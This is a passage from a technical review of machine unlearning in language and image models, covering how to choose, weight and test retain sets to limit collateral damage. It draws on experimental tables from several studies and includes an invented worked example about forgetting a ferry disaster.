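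These results concern learning, and unlearning could have the opposite effect. If training on "woodland" for one concept lowers the probability of "forest" for another, the first-order estimate implies that unlearning "woodland" would restore some of that probability. The experiment therefore shows that relatedness changes how strongly concepts affect each other, but not that unlearning one would damage the other.

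Together, the two experiments make it likely that shared structure is a cause of collateral damage and that related meaning is one source of shared structure. Related meaning can't be the only source, because Wybitul and colleagues changed the damage about fourfold without changing what any article meant.

Neither experiment tests whether particular distant concepts are coupled. Most of Wybitul and colleagues' retain set is far from biology, but they average its loss over subjects such as culture, geography and history. Yao and colleagues use weakly related concepts only as a comparison group. Researchers could test for coupling directly by using SGTM to steer two unrelated subjects into the same designated weights, unlearning one, and measuring the damage to the other.

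## Choosing a retain set

Closeness in meaning accounts for part of the damage from unlearning. It misses questions that share only a form with the target and concepts that are fragile whatever the target, and it cannot reflect differences between models. A retain set built only from the target's neighbours therefore leaves gaps. The evidence points to a procedure with five steps:

1. Collect candidates in several ways: by meaning, by wording, by shared terms, by co-occurrence with the target, and at random. Discard any that express the target itself, and set aside part of each group for the final test.
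2. Run a short trial unlearning on a copy of the model, using the same method as the real run.
3. Measure the damage to every candidate.
4. Build the retain set from all the groups, with more weight on the candidates that the trial damaged most.
5. Unlearn from the original model with this retain set, then test on the concepts set aside from every group.

This is a synthesis. Different studies support individual steps, but no published study seems to have tested the whole procedure.

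### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer wants a language model to forget the sinking of a ferry called the Marigold. The developer collects six candidate topics, runs a trial, and records how much the model's average loss rises on each. Of the 420 retain questions in the budget, each topic gets 20, and the other 300 are divided in proportion to the increase in loss, at 200 questions per unit.

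| Topic | Reason for inclusion | Similarity to target | Rise in loss | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other ferry disasters | Meaning | 0.8 | 0.30 | 80 |
| The ferry company | Meaning | 0.7 | 0.10 | 40 |
| Race results, asked in the same form | Wording | 0.2 | 0.40 | 100 |
| The marigold flower | Shared term | 0.3 | 0.20 | 60 |
| The home port | Co-occurrence | 0.5 | 0.00 | 20 |
| Byzantine coins | Random draw | 0.1 | 0.50 | 120 |

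A retain set made up of the two topics most similar to ferries, the unlearning target, would cover 0.40 of the 1.50 units of collateral damage, or 27%. The worst-hit topic, coins, has no connection with ferries. It may be a receiving hub, meaning a topic that tends to be damaged whatever the target is. A second trial on an unrelated target would show whether unlearning damages knowledge of coins there too.

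Suppose the real run raises the loss by 0.02 on the coin questions in the retain set, by 0.10 on other coin questions, and by 0.35 on medieval seals, a random topic the developer had set aside. The protection extends to coins in general but not to seals. The developer would then add seals to the retain set, draw new random topics for testing, and run the unlearning again.

### Candidates by meaning, wording and shared terms

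*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* introduces SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events), a dataset that contains most of these groups. Its four targets are the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each target, Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed topics in 16 tiers of decreasing closeness, and the researchers checked them by hand. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 covers other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. The next tiers cover similar subjects, such as the shuttle Columbia and its loss, and later tiers cover other accidents and space missions.

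Three more groups test other kinds of closeness. Syntactic questions copy the form of a forget question but change the subject. For example, one forget question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle Challenger broke apart, and the matching syntactic question asks how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres. Lexical questions share a word with the target, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific Ocean. The last group covers general knowledge, such as the year Julius Caesar was assassinated.

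To test whether the extra groups matter, the researchers first had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct unlearn the Challenger disaster, using retain questions chosen by meaning alone. The table shows accuracy in per cent. PDU treats unlearning as constrained optimisation, and JensUn trains the model to refuse.

| Method | Related topics, trained on | Related topics, held out | Same form | Shared word | General knowledge |
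|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 27.7 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 70.0 | 86.0 |
| Gradient difference | 44.9 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 42.0 | 64.0 |
| NPO | 76.5 | 20.8 | 26.0 | 58.0 | 85.0 |
| PDU | 46.4 | 24.0 | 20.0 | 64.0 | 87.0 |
| JensUn | 26.9 | 36.0 | 24.0 | 64.0 | 88.0 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 37.6 | 34.0 | 56.0 | 84.0 |

The retain set contained no questions with the same form or with a shared word, and all five methods lost accuracy on both groups. Scores in those two columns move in steps of 2 points, which suggests about 50 questions per group, so a 2-point drop is probably a single question. JensUn++, the researchers' proposed method, lost no accuracy on either group. Accuracy on general knowledge hardly changed except under gradient difference, so a developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed most of the damage.

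Damage from shared words can depend on the word's exact form. RMU disrupted the model's answers whenever "Challenger" appeared with a capital letter, whatever the question was about, but not when the word was in lower case.

The researchers then trained each method on SUITE's training split, which includes half of the questions in tiers 0 to 10 and in the syntactic and lexical groups, and a third of the general knowledge questions. A fact counts as recoverable if the model still gives the answer to at least one phrasing of a question about it. Retain accuracy is the average over the retain groups.

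| Method | Recoverable facts, meaning only | Recoverable facts, SUITE | Retain accuracy, meaning only | Retain accuracy, SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Gradient difference | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% | 36% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
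| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

With SUITE, forgetting and retention both improved for every method except NPO and RMU. NPO improved in forgetting, but its retain accuracy fell by a point. RMU retained more but still failed to forget. The paper's conclusion lists only RMU as an exception.

The wider choice of retain questions can't explain all of the improvement in retention. SUITE also adds reversed questions to the forget set, which ask for the event instead of the detail, and these probably explain much of the improvement in forgetting. The test questions follow the same recipes as the training questions, so the gains on syntactic and lexical questions may be smaller for forms and words that SUITE doesn't include. Gradient difference nearly doubled its retain accuracy while forgetting more, so weaker unlearning can't explain that gain.

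### Candidates by co-occurrence

Unlearning can damage concepts that often appear with the target, even if they don't resemble it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, found that erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 can also suppress the concept "person". They generated images from prompts about a person and used CLIP to pick the best label from "person" and 80 unrelated object names. CLIP picked "person" for 97% of the original model's images, 89% after ESD, 36% after AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts, and 11% after STEREO. After STEREO removed Van Gogh's style, the equivalent figure for "stars" fell from 89% to 31%.

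These scores depend on the model that judges the images. When Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar image-and-text model, AdvUnlearn scored 80% on "person" and the original model 47%. These scores contradict their claim that the ranking of methods holds under both. Human annotators provide better support for the CLIP scores, as their counts had a correlation of 0.905 with those scores across three concepts and five models. The main exception was STEREO on "person", where the human figures were present but barely recognisable.

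ReCARE builds its list of protected words from images of the target. For each image, CLIP finds the words that fit best, and the most frequent words across all the images become candidates. For the tench, a freshwater fish, the candidates include "freshwater" and "sturgeon" but also "male", which would not appear in a list of similar fish. "Male" is presumably there because anglers pose with their catch.

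ReCARE then groups the candidates into six clusters and discards the clusters closest to and furthest from the target in text embedding. A second filter removes any words that still resemble the target. For nudity, the first step drops explicit words such as "naked", the second drops subtler ones such as "stripped" and "body", and words such as "person" and "woman" remain.

The filtering makes the unlearning harder to reverse, as well as protecting the retained concepts. Kim and colleagues attacked the unlearned models by learning a new text embedding for nudity from a few images. The attack succeeded 11.1% of the time with both filters and 27.1% with neither. Including near-synonyms in the retain set apparently helps preserve the target concept, much as training on closely related texts restored knowledge of hazardous biology in the WMDP experiments. This is a problem for a procedure that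 weights candidates by damage, because a trial would probably find "naked" among the worst-hit words. The procedure would then give it the most protection unless the developer had already discarded it.

ReCARE scored 94% on "person", but "person" is one of the words it trains on. The result shows that the method can protect a word it trains on, but leaves open whether it protects other things that appear alongside nudity.

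### Ranking by distance and ranking by damage

Once the candidates are in place, most existing methods rank them by their distance from the target inside the model. Adaptive Neighborhood Sampling, from *What Should LLMs Forget*, sorts the retain examples by distance from the forget set and gives the example at rank $r$ the weight

$$w=1+\beta\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{r}{\alpha n}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of retain examples, $\alpha$ is the share that gets extra weight, and $\beta$ sets how much. For example, with $n=1000$, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=4$, the closest example has a weight of nearly 5, the 100th has 3, and all those from the 200th onwards have 1. The closest 200 examples then account for 43% of the draws instead of 20%.

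This sampling was the last of three additions to an unlearning method based on reinforcement learning, tested on questions about famous people. With one training algorithm (PPO), it raised the retain score from 61.6 to 67.7. With another (GRPO), it raised the score from 65.3 to 71.1, recovering most of the drop from 71.9 that the first two additions had caused. Forgetting changed by half a point or less in both cases. The retain score covers only the targets' neighbours, which are the examples the sampling favours.

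Calculating the distances takes one pass through the retain set, and they stay valid during training. Rankings from different points in a run had a rank correlation of 0.998.

George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, rank candidates for an image generator by the model's own predictions. They add noise to an image representation, ask the model to estimate the noise under each of two prompts, and measure how far the estimates differ:

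$$d(p_a,p_b)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl\|\epsilon_\theta(z_k,t_k,p_a)-\epsilon_\theta(z_k,t_k,p_b)\bigr\|^2$$

Here $z_k$ is a noisy input, $t_k$ is its stage in the denoising process, $K$ is the number of inputs, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's noise estimate. Training replays prompts for the concepts with the smallest distance to the target, to keep the model's behaviour on those concepts close to what it was. George and colleagues argue that CLIP similarity is a poor substitute because the generator can make very different predictions for two prompts that are close in CLIP's text space. They report that their distance selects better replay concepts than CLIP does. They recalculate the ranking before removing each new target because every removal changes the model.

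Both methods measure similarity using the model itself instead of human judgement, which should improve the ranking of nearby concepts. Neither looks for distant concepts that are fragile. Adaptive Neighborhood Sampling gives them the lowest weight. Locality-aware replay never ranks them, because its candidates come from a language model's list of related concepts.

A trial run can find the examples that unlearning damages. The weighting formula would work just as well if $r$ were the rank by measured damage instead of by distance. The closest test of this idea is in fine-tuning. Jin and Ren used matrix completion to choose passages for replay, which beat random replay in most setups but had little practical gain.

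Some of the candidate topics that appear worst hit will rank there only because of measurement noise. Loss is a better measure than accuracy here because it reflects small changes in every answer. Ranking the topics on one half of their questions and again on the other half would show how much of the ranking is real.

Damage can also move to other concepts once the retain set is in place. Adversarial preservation, another method from Bui and colleagues, is designed to protect the concepts most sensitive to the parameter change. Repeating the search during unlearning would let developers update the retain set as the damage moves, but it would require more measurements. A developer with a smaller budget could instead run a second trial with the first version of the retain set included.

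### How much retain data, and in what order

The variety of retain examples may matter more than their number. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) modify RMU so that activations from forget texts move towards nearby activations from retain texts instead of a random vector. In one experiment, they removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B with 500 general Wikipedia texts as retain data, then repeated this with smaller subsets. They showed the model the same total number of retain examples each time, counting repeats, so each text in the smallest subset of 25 appeared 20 times as often as in the full set. The second score below is for MMLU questions that follow a hazardous question, and the third is for those that follow a short biological cue related to the removed material.

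| Distinct retain texts | MMLU | After a hazardous question | After a related cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6% | 41.8% | 56.3% |
| 250 | 52.9% | 44.2% | 48.4% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 52.0% | 53.1% |
| 50 | 54.9% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| 25 | 56.0% | 51.8% | 48.4% |

MMLU accuracy did not fall steadily as the retain set shrank, and the second-largest subset gave the worst result. But retain data still matters. When Ling and colleagues removed the retain term altogether, MMLU accuracy fell to 26.8%, close to guessing.

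The other two columns are harder to interpret. Scores after a hazardous question were higher with less retain data, but the table doesn't show how much each model forgot. A model that forgets nothing scores 55.8% on this test, so some of the higher scores may reflect weaker unlearning. Scores after a related cue were lower for every smaller subset, but the differences may be small in absolute terms. These scores are all multiples of 1/64, so the test probably has 64 questions, which would make the largest gap five questions.

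The experiment suggests that a developer needs few examples to preserve general ability. It used only general retain texts, so it does not show how many examples are needed to protect a particular neighbour or hub.

Bushipaka and colleagues varied the kind of neighbour instead. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 20 little-known people and then removed that knowledge, using retain sets with questions about direct neighbours, indirect neighbours or an equal mix. Each set also had 293 general-knowledge questions. The first number in each cell is the forgetting score, and the second is utility on a separate test set covering all the groups. Higher is better for both, and the scores before unlearning were 0.30 and 0.73.

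| Retain set | Gradient difference | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct neighbours | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.76 |
| Indirect neighbours | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Both | 0.97 / 0.55 | 0.61 / 0.74 | 0.57 / 0.79 |

They recommend a mix of direct and indirect neighbours, but the mix did not clearly beat indirect neighbours alone. It had lower utility with gradient difference and NPO, and much less forgetting with DPO. There were 1,144 questions for indirect neighbours and only 364 for direct ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether the kind of neighbour or the amount of data made the difference.

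The study also compared ways of pairing forget and retain examples. One-to-one sampling uses one retain question for each of the 98 forget questions in every pass. Cyclic sampling goes through all 1,801 retain questions and repeats the forget questions alongside them. Modular sampling does the same but pairs each person's forget questions only with retain questions linked to that person, and pairs the general questions at random.

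| Sampling | Gradient difference | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, random | 0.35 / 0.73 | 0.35 / 0.72 | 0.36 / 0.71 |
| Cyclic | 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.80 |
| Modular | 0.89 / 0.70 | 0.65 / 0.79 | 0.82 / 0.79 |

Bushipaka and colleagues call one-to-one sampling ineffective, and models trained with it barely forgot anything. But its main weakness was short training. Four passes gave it 392 pairs, compared with 7,204 for the other two schemes, so it made only about a twentieth as many updates. When they ran it with DPO for 100 passes, or 9,800 pairs, it scored 0.79 on forgetting and 0.78 on utility, close to modular sampling.

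Modular sampling clearly outperformed cyclic sampling only with DPO. With gradient difference, utility was somewhat higher but forgetting was somewhat weaker. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* reports that a related kind of pairing, in which each retain question has the same format as its forget question, helped every method.

### Testing beyond the retain set

A developer who checks only the retain examples can conclude that unlearning improved the model even when it lowered accuracy on held-out questions. In the experiment with retain questions chosen by meaning, NPO raised accuracy on the questions it trained on from 27.7% to 76.5%, but accuracy on held-out questions about topics in the same tiers fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. Gradient difference and PDU show the same pattern.

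Much of this depends on the retain loss. Gradient difference, NPO and PDU train on the recorded answers, which a model can memorise. JensUn and RMU instead keep the model close to its original behaviour on the retain questions. They left accuracy almost unchanged on both the trained and the held-out questions, but accuracy on tier 0, the facts about the shuttle itself, fell from 44% to zero with both methods.

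Held-out questions about listed topics are a weaker test than questions about unlisted topics, so SUITE keeps tiers 11 to 15 entirely out of training. One test used the SUITE training data to remove all four targets in turn from a Ministral model with 3 billion parameters.

| Method | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15 (never trained on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 38.7% | 40.5% | 58.8% |
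| Gradient difference | 12.0% | 26.2% | 38.6% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 25.8% | 44.2% |
| PDU | 18.7% | 29.1% | 42.6% |
| JensUn | 24.0% | 35.5% | 49.6% |
| JensUn++ | 29.3% | 37.0% | 53.0% |

With gradient difference, the model lost about a third of its accuracy both on tiers 1 to 10 and on the distant tiers. Training on the nearer tiers may have evened out a difference between the two groups, but the unlisted topics still lost accuracy despite their distance. Tier 0 lost the largest share of its accuracy with four of the five methods, even though half of its questions were in the training data.

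Whether unlearning damages a model's answer can depend as much on the question's context as on its topic. In their main comparison on Zephyr-7B, Ling and colleagues found that RMU lowered MMLU accuracy only from 58.1% to 56.5%. When a hazardous question preceded the MMLU question, RMU lowered accuracy from 55.9% to 29.5%, while the model trained with RA² scored 42.2%. In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but produced gibberish when a preface about biosecurity came first. A final test should therefore include some harmless questions with material related to the target nearby.

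### Selecting data or constraining the update

Gradient projection protects retained knowledge by removing the harmful part of each update, whereas a retain set counteracts the harm with training. In a simple case they are the same thing. Take a forget example with gradient $g=(3,1,0)$ and a retain example with gradient $r=(3,0,1)$. With a retain weight of $\lambda$, the parameters move along $g-\lambda r$, and the retain loss changes by about

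$$\eta\,(g\cdot r-\lambda\,r\cdot r)=\eta\,(9-10\lambda).$$

The retain loss still rises by $4\eta$ at $\lambda=0.5$ but doesn't change at $\lambda=0.9$, where the update is exactly the one projection would give.

If several retain examples have gradients $r_1,r_2,\dots$ at right angles to one another, projection subtracts each of them with the weight

$$\lambda_k=\frac{g\cdot r_k}{\|r_k\|^2}.$$

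The numerator is the first-order damage to example $k$, so choosing retain data in proportion to damage imitates projection as long as the gradients have similar lengths and don't overlap much. When they do overlap, protecting one example partly protects others. Projection accounts for this by solving for all the weights together, but sampling by damage doesn't, so it can select too many near-identical questions.

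A penalty for departing from the original model's predictions also takes effect later than projection. The penalty is at its minimum when unlearning begins, so its gradient is zero and it can only repair damage that has already started. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* describes this pattern, in which the forget gradient dominates early and the retain gradient dominates later. JensUn++ rescales the forget loss to balance the two gradients. Projection acts from the first step because it uses the gradients of the retain losses themselves.

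A retain loss responds to whatever damage has occurred, including damage that projection misses because projection relies on first-order estimates. Projection also needs gradients for every protected example, which takes a lot of memory in a large model, and protecting more examples can leave less of the forgetting update intact.

Little evidence compares the two directly. In Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, replaying old questions worked less well than freezing the parameters on which those questions conflicted with new ones. In Lee and colleagues' image experiments, projection was the best method for protecting concepts of the same kind as the target, but it did slightly worse than two other methods on concepts of a different kind. This would be expected if their list of concepts to protect contained only ones close to the target. Projection still requires someone to choose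 what to protect, so the two approaches can be combined by using a trial run to make the list and projection to protect what is on it.

### Costs and choices that may not transfer

A trial unlearning run is quick for a language model of ordinary research size. Ling and colleagues report that RMU took about a minute and a half to train on Zephyr-7B, and that their evaluation took longer, at about eight minutes. Other methods are much slower. AdvUnlearn took 21.8 hours in Kim and colleagues' comparison, and ReCARE took half an hour. Forecasting the damage from the data alone, as in *PREUNLEARN*, avoids the trial run, but the forecasting method must first be fitted to many completed runs.

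Results from a trial that uses a fast method to save time may not carry over to a slow method used for the real run. In the table for retain questions chosen by meaning, gradient difference cut accuracy on questions with the same form from 36% to 6%, a much larger share than it cut from questions with a shared word. RMU cut accuracy on questions with a shared word from 70% to 56% but barely changed it on questions with the same form. A trial with RMU would therefore have put the weight on questions with a shared word, the wrong group for gradient difference. Bushipaka and colleagues also found that replacing direct neighbours with indirect ones reduced forgetting with gradient difference and NPO but increased it with DPO, and they could not explain why.

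A short trial with the right method can also mislead. Parameters move far from their starting point during a full run, and the concepts damaged first may not be the most damaged by the end. Ranking concepts by damage at several points in the trial would show whether the order has stopped changing.

Damage to something nobody listed is the hardest failure to rule out. If 1% of topics are fragile, even a random sample of 299 topics has about a 5% chance of missing all of them. At 20 questions per topic, a developer would have to write and check 5,980 questions before the trial begins. If the same concepts were fragile across targets, this would take less work, because a developer who found them once could keep them in every later retain set for the same model.
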